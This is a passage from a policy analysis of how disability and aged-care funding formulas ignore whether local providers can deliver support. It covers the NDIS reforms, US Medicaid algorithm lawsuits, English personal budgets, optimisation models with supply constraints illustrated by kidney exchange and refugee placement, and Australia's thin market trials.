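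Appeals have much the same limits. A day after the first report, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025) said that agency executives had confirmed to a Senate hearing that most participants would be unable to appeal to an outside body against their total funding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) makes the change sound smaller, stressing that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, keeps its role and has the same powers as the delegate. Those powers are narrow, though. The tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the method correctly, and it can arrange a new assessment, but it has to use the same formula as the agency.

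This differs substantially from the present system. Participants brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal in the year to June 2025, 76% more than the year before, and Lyons reports that the agency's decision changed in 73% of them. Some of those changes presumably corrected planners' bad judgements, which a consistent method might prevent. Others may have been based on a fact that no standard assessment would pick up.

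Someone who cannot find a therapist would gain little from either route, because the assessment may be accurate and the delegate may have applied every rule, leaving no error to correct. A delegate who knows that the local clinic is not taking new clients can explain this at the optional meeting where staff go through a new plan with the participant, but cannot enter it in the calculation.

### Why the designers leave supply out

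The department's fact sheet says that people "with similar support needs should receive similar planning outcomes". Need should be assessed the same way wherever a person lives. Two people with the same spinal injury need the same help to get out of bed, even if one lives in Melbourne and the other in the Kimberley. An assessor who rated the second person's need lower because carers are scarce there would be mistaking a shortage of carers for a lower need.

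The department also wants a standard way to collect information about participants' needs. It says the current lack of one has led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. Leaving the use of local knowledge to each planner's discretion would bring back some of that inconsistency, because one planner might know about a mobile physiotherapist when a colleague doesn't.

This is a good reason to keep supply out of the assessment of need, but a weaker reason to keep it out of the steps that follow. The NDIS method already gives people with equal needs different budgets by adding money for remoteness and deducting help from relatives. Neither step requires the assessor to change the assessment of need. A planner could likewise assess need without regard to where the person lives, then check separately whether the resulting plan can be supplied.

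The legislation leaves some room for local conditions, but treats them as factors that affect need. Before making the budget rules, the minister must be satisfied that the rules adequately allow for the variety of factors that may affect a participant's need for support, including environmental ones. A lack of accessible buses in a town might count because it increases residents' need for help with transport, but the lack of an occupational therapist is harder to include because it doesn't change their need for occupational therapy.

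Respondents to an earlier consultation did raise the problem. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026), a summary of 1,518 responses, respondents warned that plans in thin markets may look adequate on paper but be unusable in practice. They also asked the agency not to treat low utilisation as evidence that someone needs less support. The department's follow-up, *NDIS rules* (2026), lists a request to address regional gaps and make budgets "reflect service availability". In reply, the department promises details of the calculations and greater flexibility, but does not address availability.

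Flexibility can still help some people. Therapy money, which is usually stated now, will become part of a flexible budget that participants can also spend on help at home. Someone with therapy money but no therapist in town could then buy more help at home, though they would still have no therapy. Specialist housing, home modifications and behaviour support will remain stated, and people in a town with no providers would have nothing else to buy.

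Testing is unlikely to reveal how often this happens. By the end of September 2026 the NDIA had completed more than 3,000 simulated assessments and had begun testing in remote and very remote communities. The stated aims are to refine the process and to see whether the amounts it generates suit people's needs. Since nobody spends a simulated budget, a test could produce the right figure for a participant in Arnhem Land without anyone discovering that the nearest provider had stopped taking clients. The agency could find out cheaply by asking a sample of the remote volunteers to call providers and check whether the supports in their mock plans are available.

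### Support at Home, and a queue for money

Support at Home, Australia's programme for older people who need help at home, also sets funding without accounting for local providers' capacity, and it openly enforces a separate limit. It replaced Home Care Packages in November 2025. An assessor asks standard questions from the Integrated Assessment Tool about the person's health, memory, everyday abilities and circumstances. An algorithm uses the answers to place the person in one of eight ongoing funding levels, which at launch ranged from about $11,000 to $78,000 a year. When the programme began, assessors could not override the level, though the older person could ask for a review. The government gives separate grants to some providers in thin markets.

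After approval, a person joins a national queue, in order of priority, and receives the money only when the government releases a place. More than 100,000 people were waiting in early 2026. Almost all the places the government was then releasing were interim ones, which provide 60% of the full amount until more money becomes available. At the fifth level, which was worth about $39,700 a year at launch, a person with an interim place would receive about $23,800.

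Limited public funding causes this queue, though it is easily mistaken for a shortage of care workers. In the formula x = min(b, d, s), the usable budget b is zero while the person waits and 60% of the approved amount during the interim period. More public money would shorten the queue even if no new carers joined the workforce. It might also reveal a second queue, for providers, as happened when some older people in regional areas received their funding but found no provider to spend it on.

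A person who is assigned a place has 56 days to sign an agreement with a provider, and can ask for another 28, before the government may withdraw the place. The deadline is sensible when the person causes the delay, because somebody else could use the money. But if every local provider is full, it penalises the person for a shortage that was not considered in the assessment.

One advantage of the Support at Home queue over the NDIS's arrangements is that the government counts it. An NDIS participant gets a budget without joining a national queue, then waits on the private lists of individual clinics and agencies, which nobody adds up.

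### Arkansas and Idaho

In two American states, a formula replaced discretion in setting Medicaid entitlements, and the people affected went to court. In both cases the argument was about whether the state had calculated need fairly, and supply barely came up.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person would get, guided by a standard assessment. In 2016 the state began to use an algorithm. Nurses still asked the questions, but the algorithm used the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours, and the nurse could not change the result. The state cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several people in her position. During the case it emerged that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and given hundreds of people the wrong number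 of hours. In 2018 a state court struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment.

Researchers built the algorithm's groups to predict how much care people use relative to one another, and the state then assigned hours to each group. Such a system can rank people well without showing that 32 hours is enough for anyone. It also provides no information about whether an agency will send a carer for all 32. Correcting the cerebral palsy error would have given people a fairer claim on carers' time without changing the number of carers in each county.

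Idaho used a formula to set annual budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor completed an inventory of each person's needs, and a statistical model based on past participants' needs and costs turned it into a dollar figure. People could appeal, or ask for an exception on health and safety grounds. After many budgets fell in 2011 and 2012, the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho brought a class action. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. It had discarded most of the records it gathered to build the model, because they were incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 a federal court held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated participants' right to due process, and the state agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

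A model based on past spending, like Idaho's, indirectly reflects supply. If some people went without care because no carer was available, the model will predict lower costs for people like them.

Suppose two counties have equal numbers of participants, all of whom need 100 hours of support. Providers can supply all 100 hours in the first county but only 40 hours per person in the second. A model that predicts past use from need alone will predict the average, 70 hours, for everyone. If entitlements are set at that level, people in the first county lose 30 hours that their providers could have delivered, while people in the second still get 40. Average delivered support falls from 70 hours to 55.

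If the state refits the model every year, the grant falls to 55 hours, then 47.5, and approaches 40, so the shortage in one county gradually comes to determine the entitlement in both. Adding county to the model as a variable would protect people in the county without the shortage, but the grant in the other would become 40 hours, and the state's records would show a lower "need" there.

The court record does not establish that this happened in Idaho, but it is a risk for any planner that learns from past payments. An AI system much better at predicting past use than Idaho's model would reproduce the shortage more closely. The NDIS may face the same risk. Its funding for therapy and support coordination will depend on relative levels of need, and the department has not published how it will convert those levels into dollars. If it bases the amounts on what participants used to spend, it will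 carry old shortages of therapists into the new budgets. It can avoid this by using clinical judgements of how much therapy people need.

### England's provisional budgets

English councils have used formulas more loosely. From the mid-2000s the charity In Control promoted resource allocation systems as part of the move to personal budgets. A person answers a questionnaire about their needs, often with a social worker, and the council converts the resulting score into an indicative budget. It usually does this with a table calibrated to the cost of its existing care packages and to the total it can spend. The person and the social worker then plan the support, and the council sets the final budget after seeing the plan. There is no national formula. Each council chose its own questions and values, some declined to publish them, and some have since gone back to costing each person's plan directly.

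The courts have accepted these systems on the understanding that the first figure is provisional. In *KM v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), which concerned a young man with severe disabilities, the council's standard table stopped at about £61,000 a year, but the council raised its offer to about £85,000 after a further calculation. The UK Supreme Court upheld the decision, treating the resource allocation system as a starting point from which the council had to work out the actual cost of meeting the person's needs.

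Supply can affect the budget at that second stage. The Care Act 2014 places a duty on councils to meet eligible needs. Under national guidance on the Act, they must consider local market intelligence and the cost of good local care, so that the person can obtain appropriate care with the amount in the budget. This mostly concerns price, and a council may respond to a shortage simply by offering more money per hour. But the council must also consider whether the care can be obtained, which is a question about s, before the budget becomes final.

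How well the check works depends on how the plan was prepared. A social worker who has rung six agencies and found that none can cover Tuesday mornings can tell the council while the plan is still a draft. Pricing the plan from a standard hourly rate gives the social worker no more information about the local market than the questionnaire provides.

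## How can a planner represent what the world can supply?

A social worker who rings six agencies before the council settles a budget is checking whether the local market can supply one person's plan. A planner that sets thousands of budgets needs to make the same check by calculation. It can use operations research, the mathematics of planning under limits, which involves stating a goal, writing down the conditions that every plan must meet, and searching for the best plan that meets them. A condition that rules out plans that cannot be carried out is called a feasibility constraint.

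### The same problem with and without supply

Suppose person i needs nᵢ hours of support a week. The planner grants a budget that buys bᵢ hours at a price of p, places a value vᵢ on each of those hours, and has M dollars to give out. With an allocation objective, its problem is to

maximise Σ vᵢbᵢ, subject to bᵢ ≤ nᵢ for each person and Σ pbᵢ ≤ M

Everything here concerns either need or money. A delivery objective is a goal scored on what people receive, so it replaces the granted hours with delivered hours, xᵢ. It also needs a limit for each place. If providers in place j can offer Sⱼ hours, the problem becomes

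maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ ≤ nᵢ for each person, Σ pxᵢ ≤ M, and Σ xᵢ ≤ Sⱼ for the people in each place

A planner that funds several services needs a separate limit for each combination of place and service, because spare cleaners can't provide speech therapy. The money condition now counts what the scheme pays out, so money that nobody can spend in one place remains available for something else.

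In a hypothetical example, a city with 100 people can supply 1,200 hours of care a week, and a remote district with 20 people can supply 100. Each person needs 10 hours a week and seeks all of them. An hour costs $100, and the planner values every hour equally. Its weekly budget is $120,000, exactly enough to pay for the 1,200 hours that the 120 people need.

Under the first formulation, the planner grants everyone 10 hours and gets a perfect score. Providers then deliver 1,000 hours in the city and 100 in the remote district. Together, that is 92% of the hours granted. City residents get all 10 of their hours, remote residents get 5 each, and $10,000 goes unspent. The table compares this with three other plans.

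| Plan | Hours granted | Hours delivered | Delivered as a share of granted | Hours per remote resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everyone their need | 1,200 | 1,100 | 92% | 5 |
| Double the remote grants | 1,400 | 1,100 | 79% | 5 |
| Cut the remote grants to 5 hours | 1,100 | 1,100 | 100% | 5 |
| Grant need, and spend the unspent $10,000 on a visiting team at $200 an hour | 1,200 | 1,150 | 96% | 7.5 |

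The first three plans deliver identical support, although their utilisation rates range from 79% to 100%. Only the visiting team changes the support people receive, adding 50 hours at twice the ordinary price. A planner that considered only cost per hour would reject it.

The choice of formulation matters even more when money is short. With $110,000, the first planner must leave 100 hours of need unfunded, and its objective does not favor either place. Providers deliver 1,000 hours in total if it cuts those hours from the city, but 1,100 if it cuts them from the remote district, where residents still get their 5 hours each. Both plans score 92% on hours granted, even though cutting the city's hours leaves unused 100 hours that city workers could have provided.

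### Shadow prices

A shadow price is how much the objective would improve if a constraint were loosened by one unit. Most software that solves problems of the second kind can report these prices along with the plan. In the example before anyone thinks of a visiting team, they are:

- **Money:** zero, since $10,000 is already going unspent.
- **City supply:** zero, since city workers have 200 spare hours.
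- **Remote supply:** one delivered hour for each extra hour of supply.

The planner gets both a plan and a statement of what prevents a better one. The figure for remote supply holds for the next 100 hours. At that point, every remote resident has all the help they need and the money runs out.

For anyone who gets some but not all of the hours they need, the prices obey a simple rule. If λ is the shadow price of a dollar and μⱼ that of an hour of supply in place j, then

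vᵢ = λp + μⱼ

The value of the person's next hour equals the combined value of the money and worker time it uses. In a remote district with plenty of money but few workers, λ is zero and all of that value comes from the workers' time. The first formulation has no μ, so it can show a shortage of money but not a shortage of workers.

Shadow prices depend on which actions the model includes. Once the planner can hire the visiting team, another dollar buys 1/200 of an hour, so money has a positive shadow price again. An extra hour from a local worker in the remote district now adds only half an hour to the total, because paying for it uses $100 that would have bought half an hour from the team. A planner whose model omits the team would calculate, correctly for that model, that more money is useless in the remote district, but an official would be wrong to take this result as a fact about the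 district.

The prices also raise a question of fairness. Taking an hour from a city resident frees $100, which buys half an hour for a remote resident. This is a loss if all hours count equally, but worthwhile if the planner gives an hour more than twice as much weight for someone who gets 7.5 hours as for someone who gets 10. Whoever designs the planner has to choose that weight, because it can't be derived mathematically.

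### Uncertain supply

Real supply varies from week to week. Suppose the remote district has either 60 or 140 hours each week, with equal odds. The average is still 100, but a planner that promised everyone 5 hours based on that average would fall short in half the weeks.

A chance constraint requires a plan to work with at least a stated probability. If the planner promises h hours to each of the 20 residents and wants the promise to hold 90% of the time, the condition is

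P(20h ≤ S) ≥ 0.9

Only an h of 3 or less meets the requirement, because a bad week provides just 60 hours and 20 × 3 = 60. If the promise only had to hold half the time, h could rise to 7.

The planner does better to guarantee 3 hours, so that people can organise their lives around them, and to make each budget large enough to buy more when more is available. If budgets were limited to 3 hours, residents could buy only 60 hours in total even in a good week, when workers have 140 to offer. With budgets of 7 hours or more, residents would use whatever was available and receive 100 hours in total on average.

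Robust optimisation doesn't use probabilities. The planner chooses which outcomes to guard against, then picks the plan that does best in the worst of them. In this example, that also gives 3 hours. If only one week in twenty were bad, a promise that had to hold 90% of the time could rise to 7 hours, but the robust promise would stay at 3.

Preparing for the worst case every week can be very wasteful, so a common compromise is to plan for a limited number of failures. Suppose the 140 hours come from seven workers with 20 hours each. A planner that allows for any two absences can promise 100 hours, or 5 for each of the 20 people receiving care. If it allows for any four, it can promise them 3 hours each. The planner has to choose how many absences to allow for, and a local manager can probably judge that number more easily than a probability.

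### Waiting, and supply that responds to price

The model so far assumes that an hour nobody can supply this week is lost. That is right for help with a shower, but someone who needs an assessment for a wheelchair joins a list. To represent waiting, the planner keeps track of a backlog Q. If people request a hours in a week and providers can work s hours, then

next week's Q = max(0, Q + a − s)

If remote residents request 200 hours of such work a week and providers can do 100, the backlog grows by 100 hours every week. After ten weeks, a new request waits ten weeks. So a small permanent shortfall eventually does more harm than a large temporary one. A model that treats each week separately would not show this.

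*Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (Bansak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that accounts for backlogs at local offices when deciding where refugees will live in the US. Each office has an annual quota, but new arrivals also need time from a caseworker or translator, and several families sent to one office in the same week have to queue. For each family, the planner scores an office by taking the family's predicted chance of employment there and subtracting a penalty for using up the quota and an amount proportional to the office's current backlog. On the records of a large resettlement agency, the planner's placements had higher predicted employment and a smaller average backlog than the agency's actual placements.

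A second version works without knowing the backlogs. In theory it does nearly as well in most conditions, but it can fail when services are slow. Slow service is typical of thin markets, so a planner probably most needs to know queue lengths in the places where nobody records them.

Supply can also respond to what the planner pays. The fixed limit Sⱼ then becomes a function of price. A simple version for the remote district is

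S(p) = 100 × (p/100)^η

where η, the elasticity of supply, is the percentage by which hours rise when the price rises by 1%. The planner could spend the spare $10,000 on higher pay for local workers instead of a visiting team, which makes $20,000 available for the district in all. If η is 0, the same 100 hours simply cost twice as much. If η is 0.5, residents get 126 hours, and if it is 1, they get 141. The visiting team gave them 150. Higher pay beats the team only if η is above about 1.4, because the planner has to pay the new rate for the 100 hours it was already getting as well as for the extra ones.

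The e61 Institute found that changes in price caps affected the amount of service, which suggests that the elasticity of supply, η, is above zero in Australia, but it didn't estimate η for any one district. Elasticity also depends on time, because existing workers might add a few hours within a month, whereas training a therapist takes years.

### Kidney exchange: planning for matches that fall through

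Kidney exchange programmes have worked for more than a decade on the difference between the transplants a planner arranges and those that take place. Many patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is incompatible with them. Two such patient-donor pairs can swap donors, or three can exchange in a ring, and both arrangements are called cycles. A chain starts with a donor who has no patient of their own and gives to a stranger. That stranger's willing donor then gives to the next patient, and so on.

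Kidney exchange software usually picks the set of swaps with the most planned transplants, or the highest weighted total. In *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange*, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2019) found that 93% of matches failed before surgery in the US-wide exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS). In 49% of all matches, another transplant in the same cycle or chain had fallen through. In 16%, a final blood test showed that donor and patient were incompatible. The other 28% failed for reasons such as illness, a donor backing out, or the patient getting a kidney elsewhere.

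Dickerson and colleagues, who maintain the matching software for UNOS, proposed giving each possible transplant a probability q of going ahead and maximising the expected number of transplants. All the operations in a cycle must go ahead or none can, since otherwise somebody's donor would give a kidney and the patient would get nothing back. A cycle of k pairs with equal probabilities is therefore worth

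k × qᵏ

At q = 0.3, a cycle of two produces 0.18 transplants on average and a cycle of three only 0.08. The usual software selects the cycle of three because that cycle has more planned transplants. That would be the better choice if q were above two-thirds.

Chains can stop partway. If each step goes ahead with probability q once the previous one has, a chain of k steps produces q + q² + … + qᵏ transplants on average. At q = 0.3, even an endless chain averages fewer than 0.43 transplants. Suppose two donors without patients are available, and the planner can arrange either a chain of five and a chain of one, or a chain of two and a chain of three. The first plan includes six transplants and the second five, but the first produces 0.73 on average and the second 0.81. Dickerson and colleagues prove that in large pools of hard-to-match patients, with high probability, the loss from planning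 as many transplants as possible grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

They then simulated both methods on the real pools from 161 UNOS match runs between 2010 and 2014. When every transplant had a 70% chance of failing, the expected number of transplants per run rose from 0.52 to 0.67. In a second test, where the average chance of failure was still about 70% but a quarter of the possible transplants were fairly unlikely to fail and the rest very likely to, it rose from 0.51 to 1.89. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which matches were likely to fail. But the 1.89 figure is optimistic, because the simulation gave the planner the exact probability for each match.

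In a further test, the planner used an incorrect failure rate. When the true rate was 70%, any estimate from 40% to 90% produced the full gain, but estimates from 10% to 30% lost nearly all of it. A rough estimate was good enough if it fell on the correct side of one-third, because the only decision that changes much is whether to prefer cycles of two or three. A disability planner with poor data could therefore improve a plan with even a crude label such as "this clinic usually turns people away", provided that the label is right more often than not.

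The method disadvantages patients whose immune systems reject most kidneys. In some exchanges their matches fail more often, so a planner that discounts risky matches selects them less often. In simulations that included this pattern over 24 weekly rounds, these patients received 15% to 40% fewer transplants than under the usual method. When each of their transplants was counted three times, they received 1% to 19% more than under the usual method, and the total for all patients stayed about the same or rose slightly. A planner that discounted support by the chance that it would arrive would disadvantage remote residents in the same way, and would need a similar weight to correct this.

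Later work has mostly tried to rely less on exact probabilities. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) argues that the probabilistic method is very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows precisely, so it protects the plan against up to a fixed number of failures, as in the example of the seven workers. *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty* (2020) keeps unequal probabilities but handles them faster. It also proposes an objective that balances the average result against conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst cases. In the remote district, the average supply is 100 hours and the average over the worst half of weeks is 60, so a planner could aim for a weighted mix of the two.

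Another approach is to plan a repair in advance. Some cycles of three contain a cycle of two that can go ahead if the third pair drops out. If each possible transplant has a 70% chance of going ahead, a plain cycle of three yields an average of 1.03 transplants, and one with a built-in fallback yields 1.53. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the UK programme as favouring cycles with such fallbacks when choosing between plans. *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (2022) combines the two ideas in a method that chooses a match the programme can repair well after cancellations.

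In the UK, about 69% of selected transplants went ahead between 2019 and 2023, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25* gives the latest figure as 72%. Only 7% went ahead in the early UNOS exchange, but fallbacks can't explain the whole difference, because the two programmes also differ in their patients, testing and competition from other exchanges. A support plan could still include a fallback, such as a second provider or a video service that the person may use without a new decision if the first provider cancels.

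### Refugee placement: capacity as part of the problem

Refugee resettlement agencies have gone further in putting local limits into the calculation. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner developed for HIAS, an American agency that places between about 1,700 and 4,200 people a year through about 20 local offices. The planner maximises the expected number of refugees who find work, subject to a limit on how many people each office can take. It also rules out sending a family to an office that cannot support them, for example because it has no translator for their language. It has the same structure as the second formulation, with limits by place and service.

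Families arrive throughout the year, and the agency's earlier software sent each week's arrivals to the best offices with room left. That used up the most valuable places too soon. Suppose offices A and B have one place each. The first refugee to arrive has a 60% chance of work at A and 55% at B, and the second has 60% at A and 20% at B. Sending the first to A and the second to B gives a total of 0.80 expected jobs. Sending the first to B and the second to A gives 1.15.

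Shadow prices let the planner find the better arrangement before the second refugee arrives. The planner simulates the rest of the year's arrivals from recent ones and calculates each office's shadow price, which is how much employment would fall if that office had one fewer place. In the example, losing the place at A would reduce the next refugee's employment by 0.40 of a job, while losing the place at B would not reduce it. Subtracting the shadow prices gives the first refugee scores of 0.20 at A and 0.55 at B, so the planner chooses B.

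In tests on HIAS records from 2014 to 2019, the earlier method usually achieved about 90% of the employment that perfect foresight would have produced, and the new one achieved 98% to 99%, a difference of dozens of jobs a year. The comparison assumes that the predicted chances of employment are correct, so it measures how well the planner handles capacity rather than how many refugees found work. The two methods did equally well in 2018, when refugees filled only about half of the available places, because shadow prices help only when capacity is scarce.

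Official capacity figures could be badly wrong. Only 65% of the approved number of refugees arrived in 2017, and 46% in 2018, after the Trump administration cut admissions. In those years the planner held places for people who never came. HIAS staff had expected the cuts since soon after the November 2016 election, but the government didn't revise the 2017 figures until March. Ahani and colleagues therefore preferred to let staff correct the expected number of arrivals instead of building a more elaborate forecast. A disability planner could likewise let local coordinators correct its supply figures when, for example, they know a clinic has closed, without letting them change anyone's assessed need.

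There is now experimental evidence that planning within such limits can improve people's lives. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested GeoMatch, a tool they had developed, with the Swiss migration office. Half of 2,000 refugee cases were assigned to a canton the tool recommended, and the other half to one drawn at random from those with room. Over three years, the tool raised the share of months that refugees spent in work by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3%. Because the two groups had identical sets of places, the gain came entirely from better matching of refugees to cantons.

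The tool had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021, but raised employment by 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. Its models were first trained on labour market data from before the pandemic. Although the team retrained them about every three months, their rankings of the best cantons were of little use until the labour market settled.

Two differences limit what a disability scheme can learn from this. First, a resettlement agency can send people to where there is capacity, but most people with disability already have a home, and a planner has to get support to them there. Second, Swiss quotas are administrative rules, so the planner knows them exactly. How many hours care workers in a district will offer next month depends on many people's plans, and nobody announces it.

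### Where the supply figures come from

Planners often fill that gap with past use. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020), another study of US resettlement, sets each location's capacity to the number of cases it received. This is reasonable for a simulation, but doing the same in a support scheme would confuse demand with supply. In the two-place example, past use is 1,000 hours in the city and 100 in the remote district. A planner that took these as limits would conclude that both places were full, even though the city has 200 hours to spare.

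Errors in supply figures also do more damage once a planner optimises over them. Suppose ten districts each have exactly 100 spare hours, but the estimate for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120. A planner looking for the district with the most spare hours will almost certainly choose one with an estimate of 120, and 20 of those hours don't exist. The estimates are right on average, but choosing the highest one favours those that are too high.

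Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can also make a planner look better than it is. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built an artificial refugee-matching problem in which no placement policy could beat chance. The usual evaluation method, which scores a plan with a model's predictions, still showed gains of around 60%. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-estimating their own American results using refugees whom the agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have. The gains were of similar size, though several confidence intervals included zero. The Swiss trial is stronger evidence than either calculation, and its gain of about 10% is well below the 22% to 75% that earlier model-based studies reported. Switzerland's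 strict quotas and sparse data may explain part of that gap. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) argues that even an algorithm that helps on average may do worse than the old policy for some groups of arrivals.

People also change what they report when a planner acts on it. American transplant centres tend to arrange their easy matches in-house. None of the patient-donor pairs that centres entered in the UNOS exchange between October 2010 and May 2012 could have been matched at their own centre. The exchange's pool was therefore much harder to match than the true population of patients and donors. A care agency that knew its reported vacancies would bring it clients might likewise report room for easy clients and none for difficult ones. If reporting a shortage brought extra money, some agencies would presumably report shortages they did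 not have.

The more serious drawback is that a planner with a delivery objective can abandon the places with the least supply. Suppose the two-place planner has only $100,000, and an hour costs $140 in the remote district because of travel. To maximise total hours, it buys 1,000 hours in the city and none in the remote district, where 100 hours of workers' time go unused. If it instead counts each person's first 5 hours double, it buys 860 hours in the city and 100 in the remote district. This plan provides 40 fewer hours in total, but 20 people who would have received nothing now get some care.

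Treating supply as fixed can also help keep it low. Say a provider would open a branch in the remote district if it saw at least 80 hours a week of unmet, funded demand. With grants of 10 hours each, residents have 100 hours of unmet, funded demand, so the branch opens. If the planner has cut the grants to 5 hours to match supply, the unmet demand is unfunded and the branch stays closed. Next year's figures will again show 100 hours of supply, which will seem to confirm the limit. This is one reason to keep a record of need separate from the grant.

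A planner can avoid part of this trap by treating supply as something it can buy. It adds a variable yⱼ for the extra hours it could create in place j, at a cost of cⱼ each, and changes the limit to

Σ xᵢ ≤ Sⱼ + yⱼ

For example, the visiting team has c = $200. The planner can now compare spending on new supply with spending on grants, and a high shadow price in the remote district becomes a reason to send money there. The planner needs estimates of cⱼ, though, and only field trials can show whether a visiting team expected to cost $200 an hour will keep turning up.

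## Can a planner increase supply instead of taking it as fixed?

In December 2019 Australia's disability ministers agreed that every state and territory would test ways of bringing support into a thin market, and the NDIA later added its own projects. The NDIA's *Thin Market Trials Final Evaluation* (2023) covers the trials up to September 2022. The agency gave providers information about demand in some places, pooled participants' money to attract a provider in others, and contracted providers directly in three more. Each approach addresses a different reason why support might not arrive, so the results are also evidence of what was limiting supply.

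| Approach | Scale | Rise in yearly payments per person | Rise relative to a comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and introductions | 31 local areas | $23,304 | $35,004, not distinguishable from zero |
| Pooled funds | 9 projects, 114 people | $4,982 | No comparison group |
| Direct contracts, Australian Capital Territory (ACT) | 21 people | $2,592 | $237, not distinguishable from zero |
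| Direct contracts, Waratah-Wynyard, Tasmania | 30 people | $2,604 | $167 |
| Direct contracts, APY Lands, South Australia | 33 people | $15,424 | No comparison group; the agency attributes $6,631 to the contract |

The evaluators measured payments and did not examine how participants' lives changed.

### Telling providers where the demand is

The cheapest approach was what the agency calls market facilitation. Staff sent providers data on unspent budgets, phoned them, introduced them to support coordinators and held forums. This should work if providers stay away from a town because they don't know that people there have money to spend.

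To test it, the evaluators matched each participant with three similar people in areas that had no trial, using details such as age, disability, budget and past spending. They then compared how much each group's spending changed between the ten months before the trial and the ten months after:

effect = (after − before) in trial areas − (after − before) in the matched group

The subtraction removes anything that raises spending everywhere, such as growing budgets, as long as the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

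Spending in the trial areas rose by $1,942 a month per person, which was $2,917 better than in the matched group. But a few areas drove that average difference, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two areas did significantly better than their matches and five did significantly worse. Chance alone would produce one or two such results among 31 areas, so finding seven suggests that local events or poor matches affected spending more than the trials did.

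The NDIA seems to overstate the result when it calls this strong evidence that the projects added nothing to its ordinary work. The estimate of $35,000 a year is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is so imprecise that it doesn't rule out a large benefit. The payment data also left out people with no claims before or after the trial started, so it may have missed people who found their first provider through a trial.

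The reports from providers are more persuasive, although only 104 providers answered the survey, 17% of those invited. Among those who learned more about local demand from the agency, only 47% were delivering or planning to deliver more services. About half of providers named recruitment and retention as a barrier, and one said the area had enough agencies "but not the workforce to do it". In most places, providers who knew about the demand still lacked the staff to meet it. Information did seem to matter in Aurukun, a remote Queensland community where support coordinators credited the project with bringing in a new provider.

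### Sharing the cost of a visit

A provider who visits a remote community pays for flights and accommodation whether it sees one person or ten. Suppose a trip costs $5,000 and each assessment takes two hours at $200 an hour. If n people share the trip, each pays

400 + 5,000/n

One person alone would pay $5,400, but ten would pay $900 each. The provider also needs to know that the ten will turn up. If it quotes $900 each and two people drop out, it recovers $1,000 less of its travel cost.

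The NDIA's "coordinated funding proposals" deal with both problems. Support coordinators find a group of participants who need the same thing and ask providers to quote for all of them. The provider can charge the real cost of travel, split across the group, and knows before it leaves how many clients to expect. Seven of the nine projects paid for assessments, such as speech assessments or assessments of equipment needs, which a visitor can complete in two or three days.

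Of the 114 people in these groups, 98 (86%) received the support. In the next 12 months, spending on related supports was $4,982 (132%) higher per person than in the 12 months before. On Mornington Island, off Queensland, average spending rose from $652 to $7,027, according to the NDIS Review's *Efforts to date have been too narrow*. All but one of the providers the evaluators interviewed were new to the community they visited.

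The project in Katherine, in the Northern Territory, shows that removing one limit can expose another. All 16 participants had their need for equipment and home modifications assessed, but spending on those items then fell by 68%. The provider explained that equipment was hard to test and transport, and that few local businesses could modify a home. A planner that scored the project on completed assessments would have rated it a complete success despite the fall in spending.

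Pooling also depends on support coordinators who will work together. The agency abandoned some projects because coordinators would not do so. It abandoned others because one organisation dominated support coordination, or provided support as well as coordinating it. An organisation in either position has little reason to invite a competitor.

### Contracts, and the clients who did not come

In direct commissioning, the agency sets aside part of each participant's budget and contracts a provider to serve the group. In the ACT, three providers offered specialist behaviour support for people whose behaviour may put them or others at risk. In Waratah-Wynyard, three offered speech pathology and occupational therapy.

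Payments per person rose by about $2,600 a year in both places, but they rose almost as much for people who had declined the agency's invitation. The difference was $237 in the ACT and $167 in Tasmania, or about one hour of support. The Tasmanian difference is statistically significant, but the spending data include a $500 establishment fee for each participant, so the difference may not represent any extra therapy.

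The people who declined are an imperfect comparison because some already had a provider or were waiting for a particular one. Their spending may have been about to rise anyway, which would hide part of the trial's effect. One Tasmanian provider also served about seven people from outside the trial on trips that the trial paid for. Still, participants were on course to use only 61% of the money allocated in one trial and 55% in the other, which supports the view that the contracts achieved little.

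The reason was mostly a lack of clients. The contracts increased supply, but demand had become the limit. Only about a third of the people the agency approached agreed to take part, and joining meant having their plan reviewed. The contracts did not guarantee how many referrals providers would get, or when. One ACT provider hired two practitioners for the trial and had to let one go. About 60% of the ACT participants used less than half of their funding. Providers thought that people who had not asked for a support were less motivated to use it, and some families did not understand what behaviour support was for.

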